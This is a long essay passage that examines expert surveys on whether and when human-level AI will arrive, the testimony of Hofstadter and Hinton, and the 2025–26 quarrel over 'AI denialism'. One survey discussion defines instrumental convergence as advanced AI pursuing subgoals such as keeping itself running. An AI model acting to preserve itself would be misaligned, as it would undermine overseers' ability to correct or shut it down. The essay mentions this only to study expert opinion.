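The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its page for the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, that about 10 percent replied, and that the group analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake.

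The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents are asked to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of meeting this standard by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the latest edition.

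These dates can't show how many respondents think such machines are impossible, because of how AI Impacts calculates them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) fits the answers with a gamma distribution, a curve whose cumulative probability climbs from zero towards 100 percent over time. If a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that no machine will ever reach this level, her true curve would level off at 60 percent. The gamma curve can't do that, so it assigns the remaining 40 percent to later years or centuries. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses the judgement calls involved in fitting and combining these curves.

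AI Impacts also asks some respondents, chosen at random, when machines will be able to automate every occupation. In the latest edition, they gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2098, which is 56 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Because respondents were assigned at random, the two groups are unlikely to have held such different opinions beforehand, so the gap comes mostly from the questions. AI Impacts does not know exactly why it is so large. In 2016 the question about all occupations followed questions about particular ones, which may have reminded people how varied human work is.

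So the same population looks confident about this century when asked about tasks, but evenly divided when asked about occupations. The 2098 figure doesn't show how many individuals gave a low chance. Everyone might have been unsure, or half might have been nearly certain that it would happen and the other half nearly certain that it wouldn't. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions that the individual answers from 2023 are public, so someone could count the low ones.

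Critics have focused on the response rate, which was 15 percent in 2023. A reader commenting on the summary in Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that people unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. It also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. Grace, who leads the survey series, doubts the number was that high and thinks the effect would be small in any case.

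She may be right about the medians, but a rare opinion is much easier to undercount. Suppose 85 percent of the people invited did not answer, and a tenth of them refused because of their opinions. Those refusers would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If they all thought human-level AI impossible, and 2 percent of everyone else agreed, the true share would be about 10 percent, five times what the survey would show. This extreme case is far-fetched, since people can dislike a survey about AI for many reasons, but it shows why survey estimates of a very small minority's exact size don't deserve much trust.

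The latest forecast for the whole century comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition required a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) both said 80 percent.

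The median expert's other 20 percent covers the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chances that it arrives in 2120, that it costs too much, and that the panel cannot agree on whether a system is AGI. The median also doesn't show extreme answers. It could still have been 80 percent if one expert in ten had answered "zero".

### Doubts about scaling

Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by an AAAI panel thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. The panel of 24 researchers wrote about 17 topics and surveyed 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In 2025, newspapers and technology sites widely reported the finding as showing that most AI researchers doubted AGI.

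Like LeCun and Marcus, these respondents doubted a particular method. Many evidently had another kind of machine in mind, since 60 percent believed that human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, that is, to work with explicit rules and concepts. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, describes what models would need "to get anywhere near AGI", a remark that makes little sense unless AGI is possible.

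The Cybernews poll asked the same people both questions, and about 52 percent said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 3.9 percent said that it could not be achieved. Citing the AAAI figure as evidence that experts think AI is impossible may therefore overstate the number who think so by a factor of more than ten. People who believe AI is possible can also misuse the figure, by accusing three-quarters of the field of denial for holding a technical opinion about scaling.

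### What predicts doubt?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only its name, and 21 percent knew it at least fairly well. The most familiar idea was the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values, but a third had never heard of it or knew only its name.

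People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

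The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in this knowledge are associated with only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers work on these risks and know the vocabulary, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. There were probably only seven of them, because their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. A few people with extreme answers can produce much of a correlation this small.

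Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. If doubters were merely ignorant, the warnings should have changed their minds more than the news article did. Field found no significant effect. But five minutes of reading can't teach anyone much about the subject, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

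The AI Impacts survey also provides evidence against ignorance as an explanation. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as respondents overall, 5 percent. But both findings are about danger, and a person can think AI is harmless without thinking it is impossible.

Field's question about whether "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" is closer to the subject. Only 27 percent agreed that they can. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Safety researchers may have scored higher because their jobs depend on AGI being a serious prospect, or because people who already took it seriously are more likely to choose those jobs. A financial motive doesn't easily explain the low industry average, since employees of companies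 that develop AI might be expected to believe in AGI most. However, only about fourteen respondents worked in industry, and many people in industry build products unrelated to AGI.

Some evidence suggests that researchers who know the technology best are less certain about it. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and told Tech Brew (2025) that there was "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology", though only 4 percent of those contacted replied. Education may also matter, since respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. Portfolio notes that the latest edition of the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. These researchers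 may know the newest systems best, and they also have the most money at stake.

These surveys cannot separate motive from training, ignorance or selection. Field reports no breakdown of opinion by age, so his study can't test the common suspicion that older researchers are defending their life's work. A bigger problem is that the surveys did not vary what anyone stood to lose. An academic who doubts AGI would give the same answers whether she fears for her field, learned from her teachers to distrust big claims, or became an academic because she already distrusted them.

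### Hofstadter

Individual testimony can at least show what a person thinks changed their mind. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter became famous with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which he rejected Lucas's argument and saw no barrier in principle to thinking machines, but thought they would be very hard to build. He guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which did not have general intelligence, beat the world champion.

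In a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hofstadter said that he had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but that the goal had seemed too far away to worry about. Then machines mastered one thing after another that he had thought beyond them: chess, Go, translation, answering hard questions in ordinary language, even writing poetry of a sort. He also had not expected anything like deep thought to come from the networks in language models, which pass signals in one direction to produce each word. He had long argued that minds depend on loops, in which a system perceives and responds to itself.

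He now thought that machines would soon eclipse human beings. He called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience" and said he thought about it almost every day.

Hofstadter did not tell his interviewer that fear had shaped his earlier view, but he had come close to saying so in a 2018 article for *The Atlantic* about the failures of Google Translate. He wrote that the idea of machines replacing human translators "frightens and revolts me". When he read that this was about to happen, he felt he had to check for himself, partly out of terror that it might be true and partly in the hope of reassuring himself that it wasn't. He was clearly describing what Kunda calls a directional goal. He then tested the program on passages he had chosen and found many bad mistakes.

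The mistakes were real, and anyone could check them, but his wish may have affected how much he concluded from them. In June 2022 he told readers of *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", because it gave confident answers to nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had made up. Such tests were a good way to find what the machines could not do, but a much poorer way to measure how fast they were improving.

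Even so, Hofstadter is a poor example of denial. According to his former student Melanie Mitchell, he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that AI terrified him, so he was already taking the prospect seriously. He feared that the human qualities he valued most would prove easy to mechanize. Nine years later he accepted the conclusion he dreaded, although it distressed him greatly and he had little to gain. His fear may have delayed this change of mind, and it may now lead him to exaggerate how soon machines will surpass us, since a frightened person can overestimate a danger as well as deny it.

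### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, was attached to AI because he had helped develop the neural networks behind current systems. In May 2023 he left Google and began to warn the public about AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. In *MIT Technology Review* he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than us.

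For decades Hinton had assumed that artificial networks were a poor imitation of the brain and would improve as engineers made them more like it. He gave several reasons for changing his mind. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The largest language models of the time had perhaps a trillion but stored far more facts than any person, which suggested to him that their learning method might be better than the brain's. Digital networks can also share what they learn much faster than people, who have to explain things to each other. If each of a thousand copies of a network is trained on different material, engineers can combine the changes to their connections so that every copy has what all of them learned. He was also impressed that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny.

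Others can examine these arguments without knowing anything about Hinton's feelings. For instance, storing more facts than a person does not necessarily make a model a better learner, since it has read far more than anyone could. Hinton blamed his earlier view on a mistaken assumption about brains, which would make that view a plain error.

Hinton may also have had a motive for thinking that human-level AI was decades away. At a meeting in London in 2015, he told Bostrom that he did not expect it before 2070 and that he thought governments would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as the *New Yorker* reported. A researcher who loves the work and fears the result has a reason to want the result to be far off. Hinton did not say that this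 had affected his forecast, so it is only a possibility.

Neither Hofstadter nor Hinton had claimed before 2023 that artificial intelligence was impossible. Both had thought it possible but remote and came to think it might be near, as respondents to AI Impacts' surveys did on average in the same period. The two men's testimony supports the suspicion that experts can badly misjudge how soon a technology will arrive, but it does little to explain why others call it impossible.

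### What people can report about themselves

People are often wrong about why they believe or choose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and when asked whether position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. Hinton may likewise be sincere but mistaken about what changed his mind.

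People can also misremember what they used to believe. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported that students whom a speaker had persuaded to change their minds about school busing remembered their original opinion as much closer to the new one than it had been, even though they knew that the experimenters would check. A convert may instead exaggerate the change, because a dramatic conversion makes a better story. Hinton's accounts of his old forecast varied a little. In March 2023 he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and in May he gave the *New York Times* the longer range. The two statements were about slightly different things, and both roughly fit what he said in 2015, which gives us a check on his memory.

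Famous converts are also a biased sample, because scientists get interviews for changing their minds in public but not for reconsidering the evidence and keeping the same view.

Repeated surveys of the same people would avoid some of these problems, because they record each opinion before anyone knows how things will turn out. Most of the AI Impacts surveys question different samples. The forecast date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but AI Impacts also began drawing its sample from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change could come from different people answering.

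A few researchers have surveyed the same people more than once. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues re-interviewed some participants from an earlier survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The group's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although they expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. The group was so small that the 14-year shift may be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point, while 15 percent went up and 11 percent went down by more than that. Some individual ratings therefore changed more than the average did, in both directions,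 which surveys of two separate samples could not have shown.

To learn about motives, a panel like this would have to follow people's circumstances as well as their opinions. Every year the organizers could ask AI researchers how likely they think human-level AI is in principle, with present methods and by a given date, and record who had changed employer, lost a grant or started a company. If researchers who joined an AI company became more confident in human-level AI than colleagues who had started with the same opinions and stayed at their universities, their new interests would be one explanation. They might also have seen unpublished results at the company, so the organizers would have to ask about that too.

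## Who gains from doubt, who gains from belief, and is "AI denialism" a fair charge?

No surveys follow researchers from job to job, so people who suspect a motive usually argue from what someone stands to gain. Doubt about superintelligence can help companies avoid regulation and help researchers protect their field's reputation. Belief attracts investment, and today it is probably worth more money than doubt. In late 2025, a quarrel over motives broke out around the word "denialism". The charge was mostly unfair, because few of the accused critics had said that AI is impossible.

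### Doubt as a political tool

In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined how people might use doubt about superintelligence for political ends. He called skepticism politicized when people voice it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Such skepticism can still be sincere, because one statement can serve both honest inquiry and a political purpose.

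His model was the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by encouraging the idea that the science was unsettled, which made regulation look premature. Other industries later did the same about acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. They were addressing officials and the public, so they could succeed without winning the scientific argument, as long as it looked unfinished.

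Baum thought superintelligence would suit this strategy well. Large companies might build it, and they would have a financial reason to resist regulation and plenty of sincere skeptics to quote. Uncertainty about an unbuilt machine would also last. The people who understand the technology best are often the ones a regulator would restrict. Baum compared this to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer.

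Baum also suggested that some AI researchers might play down superintelligence for a reason that has little to do with company profits. They had seen grand promises end in disappointment and then funding cuts, as in Britain after Lighthill's report, and might not want the field to promise too much again. The AI100 panel's sentence about superhuman robots would fit this motive, though Baum thought the motive was weaker during a boom, when AI researchers have little reason to fear for their jobs.

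Baum showed that this could happen, but gave only thin evidence that it had. He found no advertising campaigns against superintelligence and few attacks on the scholars who worried about it. Oren Etzioni had once quoted someone comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it. Baum also offered three possible examples of politicized skepticism. The computer scientist Peter Bentley had told readers to marvel at the skill of AI specialists and not to fear AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker had dismissed the danger with arguments that Baum considered poor, but Baum knew of no record of his motives. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had an obvious interest in people thinking software harmless, but the claim that this explained his skepticism came from an outside commentator, and Baum allowed that it might be conjecture. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter* fairly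 summarized the paper as finding "small hints" of politicized skepticism and "potential for much more".

One of Baum's own figures counts against his argument. In a survey of 45 projects that aimed at AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. He answered that a company can express doubts its researchers do not share, as ExxonMobil did when its publicity questioned climate change while its scientists confirmed it. We know about ExxonMobil because people could compare its research with its public statements, but Baum had no such record for any AI company.

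He also expected companies and academics to express different doubts. A company would mostly question whether superintelligence is dangerous, since it might want to sell the benefits, while an academic worried about reputation would be more likely to question whether it is possible. If he is right, AI companies running a tobacco-style campaign would mainly tell the public that AI is safe. They would claim that superintelligence is impossible only as a second choice, hoping to persuade people that there is nothing to regulate.

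### Yampolskiy on the skeptics' biases

Yampolskiy is more confident than Baum that interests already shape opinion. He lists what many AI researchers and executives would lose if development slowed, including funding, prestige and stock options. He writes that they fear admitting any danger would lead to costly safety work, a moratorium or a ban. He also cites optimism bias, which makes people think misfortune is less likely to happen to them, and confirmation bias, which makes them interpret new information as support for what they already believe. Confirmation bias affects believers as easily as doubters.

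His best evidence is an incident he mentions in passing. After he and a colleague published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about how the paper might affect AI development and funding. These researchers were judging the paper by its consequences. But they seem to have wanted less talk about the danger, which is different from denying it. Someone who fears that a paper will alarm funders presumably expects readers to find it convincing.

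Yampolskiy leaves too little room for honest disagreement. He thinks an intelligent person who studied the best work on AI risk could hardly remain unconvinced, which makes skeptics look ignorant or biased. He judges them against a consensus among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. Yet when skeptics point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that a vote doesn't settle facts.

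Yampolskiy was more careful in a longer survey that he wrote with Vemir Ambartsoumean in 2023. They promise at the outset to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. The concession is sounder, because they surveyed published arguments, which show what skeptics think but seldom what motivates them.

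### What belief is worth

Baum worried in 2018 that companies would spread doubt. The leading laboratories now gain more from belief than from doubt, because they spend enormous sums up front and need investors and customers who expect the technology to keep improving. A Deloitte survey, cited by the entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg in VentureBeat, found that 91 percent of organizations planned to increase their AI investment in 2026. Many would presumably reconsider if they thought progress was about to stop.

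Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that companies define AGI to suit their finances. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. By this definition, a popular product could count as AGI without matching people at most tasks, and a machine that matched them at everything would not count if it were too expensive to run at a profit. The agreement shows that commercial interests can affect how companies define AGI, but not that anyone at either company formed a false belief about what machines can do.

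Prominent believers have also made sweeping claims. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells AI chips and OpenAI sells the model. Russell accused the AI100 panel of tribalism after it made an unargued claim in the other direction. By his reasoning, these two statements deserve at least as much suspicion. However, Astra's test results give Huang and Brockman more support than the panel offered for its claim.

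Belief in the danger of AI can be profitable too. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses large AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. Baum had expected something similar, and compared companies that profess concern to polluters who advertise their love of nature. Hanna and Bender make nearly the opposite accusation, that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill.

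Each accusation may be true of some company at some time, but together they cover almost anything a company could say about superintelligence. If a company doubts superintelligence, critics can say it wants to escape regulation. If it warns of superintelligence, they can say it wants regulation that hurts its rivals, and if it promises superintelligence, they can say it wants money. Since a financial motive could explain any of these statements, it doesn't help us much to decide which of them the company believes.

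Critics also have interests, though much less money is involved. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con*, and Bender helped popularize the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them. Her reputation would suffer if most people came to think that language models do understand words. Researchers who study catastrophic risks likewise need those risks to be real, or at least plausible, to keep their funding.

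### The hope of rescue

Some believers may want more from AI than money. Hanna and Bender describe people who hope for a "robot god" that will save humanity and let them live on in post-human form. Anyone who hopes a machine will cure ageing needs it to arrive before they die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly proposed a law that most favorable predictions about future technology fall near the latest date the forecaster could expect to be alive.

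Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in work first published in 2012, and their results did not support it. They had collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. For 65 predictions of human-level AI, they knew the forecaster's age or could tell from the predicted date that the forecaster would be dead by then. They compared each of these dates with the forecaster's expected death, assuming everyone lives to 80.

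AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating forecasters' ages with their predicted waiting times. If everyone expected AI at the end of an 80-year life, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10, and the correlation would be −1. In a version of the same data, it was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 percent of the variation in waiting times. AI Impacts concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, though some other effect might be hiding it.

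These tests count against one specific form of wishful thinking. They do not rule out wishful thinking in general, because someone who longs for rescue might expect it well before the last possible moment. They also cannot detect the same bias in doubters. Someone who dreads AI has a reason to predict it will arrive just after her own death, and in a mixed group her bias would partly cancel the bias of hopeful people. The method cannot include people who say "never", because they give no date.

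Armstrong and Sotala (2015), in *How we're predicting AI*, also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. That finding is less secure, because AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* argues that they misread a column in their data. They took it to mark predictions by experts, when it apparently marked predictions that relied on expert authority. The mistake does not affect the lifetime test, which depends on the predictors' ages.

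### Rosenberg's diagnosis

Louis Rosenberg is a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI. In late 2025 he published "The Rise of AI Denialism" in the online magazine Big Think, along with the companion article in VentureBeat. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years ago, and it is still improving quickly.
2. Yet journalists and influencers say that progress has stalled, that AI produces "slop" and that the boom is a bubble, and the public believes them.
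3. The evidence against this view is strong, so something other than evidence must explain it.
4. People may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy", which is a disturbing prospect, and denial is the first stage of grief.
5. The story of an AI bubble is therefore "a societal defense mechanism".

The third step fails for at least part of what he calls denial. As evidence against a bubble, he cites the growth in AI investment and investors' expectation that AI will permeate daily life, but investment and expectations also grow in a bubble. He also cites a McKinsey finding that 20 percent of organizations already get tangible value from generative AI. That means 80 percent do not, so someone could accept all his figures and still think AI companies are overvalued. Even if AI becomes as important as he expects, many of its investors could still lose their money, as happened with the internet.

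Rosenberg offers no survey, interview or experiment to support the fourth step. He mentions a more ordinary explanation but doesn't pursue it. He writes that public opinion turned when OpenAI released GPT-5 to mixed reviews, mostly from casual users who judged it by its surface flaws. Those users may have concluded too much from a few bad answers, but they were responding to evidence. Rosenberg also reports that many experts feel overwhelmed and "somewhat scared" by the rate of progress, and he counts himself among the worried. By his own account, then, many of the frightened people accept that AI is advancing.

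The philosopher Benjamin Bratton had already made the comparison with grief in Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, applying it to the loss of the belief that minds like ours are unique. The comparison does seem to describe some people. The web designer Brad Frost, in *Grief in the AI Age*, writes that AI set off "a real grief response" in many people, himself included. First-hand accounts like his are better evidence than an outsider's diagnosis, but people who grieve over AI generally think they are losing something real.

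The stages of grief (usually denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) have a serious defect as an explanation of disagreement, because every response except agreement counts as a symptom. In this scheme, a critic who disputes the technology is in denial, one who protests against it is angry, and one who asks for limits is bargaining.

Rosenberg's job is a poor reason to dismiss him. He has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, and his VentureBeat article predicts that AI agents will manipulate people who cannot read them in return. He argued the case "against AI" in a debate at an industry event in 2026, according to Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI*. One could reply that warnings about other systems also serve him, because his company sells a different kind of AI, which connects groups of people rather than replacing them, but that kind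 of explanation would fit whatever he said.

### The replies

Bender (2026) answered on 13 January in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She objected that the word portrays opponents of AI as frightened, ill-informed or given to wishful thinking, and wrote that "none of that is true". She said the critics she has in mind do not accept the premises that "AI" is one thing, that it is inevitable, that it has promise and that it will bring unlimited productivity. They want to discuss harms such as the theft of artists' work, the devaluing of labour and the building of huge data centres.

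Bender's answer is a good one for herself and the critics she works with. Someone who says that a company should not build something has not denied that it could. But Bender has no more evidence than Rosenberg about what AI's opponents in general think and feel. Some of them are surely afraid, though like Weizenbaum they may fear machine intelligence without denying that it is possible.

Bender also criticized Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had said on a podcast that critics were walking away too early and should give AI the hardest tests they could. She refused because she does not think it is her job to test companies' products for them. Her refusal is reasonable for most of what she says, since no test of a model's abilities could show whether its makers had stolen the training data. It is less reasonable for her claims about ability. In *The Myth of AGI*, she and Hanna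 mock the idea that a program proficient at "predicting words from other words" could do science autonomously. Models have since solved research-level mathematics problems. That is still some way from autonomous science, but anyone who makes such claims has to consider these results.

The other reply came from the opposite end of the political spectrum. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens argued that Rosenberg had confused denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, with denial, a common psychological reaction to something unpleasant. Rosenberg uses the word "denialism" in his title, but his argument describes denial, and showing that people dislike a prospect does not show that they have rejected established facts about it. Stevens called the charge of denialism "poisoning the well" because it prejudices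 readers against critics before they have heard the criticism. He also complained that Rosenberg named nobody who held the offending opinions.

Stevens has a point on both counts. But his publisher asks readers for donations to support work done in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and an organization that has already declared its conclusion has a stronger identity interest than almost any critic Rosenberg could have named. Still, anyone can check whether Rosenberg named his opponents, regardless of what Stevens's publisher believes about human beings.

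Stevens said it would be denialism to claim, for example, that AI doesn't exist, that nobody uses language models or that AI systems never improve. When Bender writes of undercutting the "thingness" of AI, she means that the label lumps together different kinds of automation and makes them sound more impressive than they are. Although this sounds like the first claim, she isn't denying that the programs exist.

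### What the accused say

The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, was more specific than Rosenberg. He considered three kinds of article denialist: those that dismiss chatbots as incompetent, those that call them stochastic parrots, and those that say they will have little economic effect. None of these claims amounts to saying that machines cannot reach human level.

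The charge is strongest against the first kind. Mounk's example is a *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted she had never used ChatGPT. Anyone who says chatbots can do nothing useful, and will not try one, is ignoring evidence they could collect in minutes. But the complaints Mounk quotes from Tolentino are mostly that AI hides bias and makes people lonelier, and she could be right about both without having used ChatGPT.

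The charge of denialism is weakest against the third. Mounk grants that the promised productivity gains have so far not appeared, which is what the articles report. He and the articles differ about the future, as forecasters ordinarily do, and he gives reasons for his view, for example that firms need time to reorganize and that regulation protects professions such as medicine.

The statements in this dispute differ greatly in how definite a claim they reject and in how good the evidence for that claim is.

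| Statement | Who makes it | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will never be creative or emotionally intelligent | Unnamed critics, according to Rosenberg | Machines that are, by a definition agreed beforehand |
| "AI" and "AGI" name nothing definite | Hanna and Bender | A definition that researchers and companies agree on and keep |
| Chatbots are incompetent | Articles that Mounk criticizes | Their results on the tasks in question |
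| The boom is a bubble | Pundits, according to Rosenberg | Profits that justify the investment |
| The AI project does harm | Bender | Evidence about the harms, whatever the machines can do |

Only the first row contains an impossibility claim, and it covers particular qualities rather than intelligence as a whole. Rosenberg replied that if critics say creativity requires inner motivation, they are defining it by how creating feels to people and ignoring how original or useful the product is. He added that machines could destroy creative jobs either way. This reply is an argument that critics could answer, and it does not depend on a diagnosis of grief.

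Mounk is convinced that AI will transform the world, but he admits that he finds it hard to act on that knowledge and that most articles in the magazine he edits do not mention it. His admission complicates his own accusation. Yampolskiy, adapting a definition from the climate change debate, says that people who accept the science but fail to act on it are in implicit denial. He was writing about the risks of AI, which Mounk takes seriously. That definition would make deniers of a great many believers, which is a reason to prefer a narrower definition.

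### Is human-level AI already here?

The accusation took a more academic form in February 2026, when *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). The four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, answered yes. If they are right, nobody can still maintain that machines will never reach human level, and it becomes important to explain why so many experts resist the conclusion.

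They assess intelligence by levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The first level is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that language models have reached the first two and that few people reach the third. They argue that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every task or work like a human brain.

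The Czech news report *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, from EuroZprávy.cz, lists their explanations for the resistance as inconsistent definitions, fear of displacement and commercial interests. Inconsistent definitions are not a motive, because two people who mean different things by AGI can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree on whether it qualifies.

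Chen and colleagues use Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection to illustrate fear. Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges "our standing as being uniquely intelligent". This is plausible, but like Turing, they infer the feeling from the subject rather than from evidence about the people who disagree.

Their remarks about commerce are more original. They say industry leaders tend to judge AI by what would make it profitable, and so demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody demands of a person. In this case a commercial interest leads people to say that AGI has not arrived, but the same kind of interest could have encouraged Huang and Brockman to say that it has. Commercial interests can evidently bias judgements about AGI in either direction, depending on what the speaker is selling and to whom.

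According to EuroZprávy.cz, the comment sets these explanations against the AAAI panel's March 2025 survey. That survey is a weak example of resistance, because its respondents doubted only the scaling of current approaches. They also cannot have been denying the comment's opening piece of evidence, a March 2025 study in which people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, because they answered before it was published.

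In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, philosophers quickly objected to the suggestion of bias. Tim Maudlin argued that it is reasonable to judge a machine and a person differently even when they give the same answers. A quick look at the grocer's is enough to tell him that something is a fruit, but it wouldn't be if he knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations. Likewise, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is relevant to what its text proves. The comparison may not settle the matter, since an imitation apple fails as soon as someone bites into it, while a model that solves a hard problem has really solved it. But Maudlin's reason for the double standard has nothing to do with wanting to feel special.

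Daniel Story noticed that the comment begins by defining AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. When critics reply that some of those tasks involve a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, meaning that it treats humans as the standard, but their own definition already does that. Another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out that many people who think intelligence needs a body readily attribute it to some molluscs, so they can hardly be defending a human privilege.

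In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied that the comment by Chen and colleagues confuses performance on particular tasks with intelligence, and that it reaches its conclusion by changing what AGI has historically meant. They may be wrong, but they make claims about tasks and definitions that Chen and colleagues can answer, and accusing them of fear would not answer those claims.

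### Where the charge comes closest

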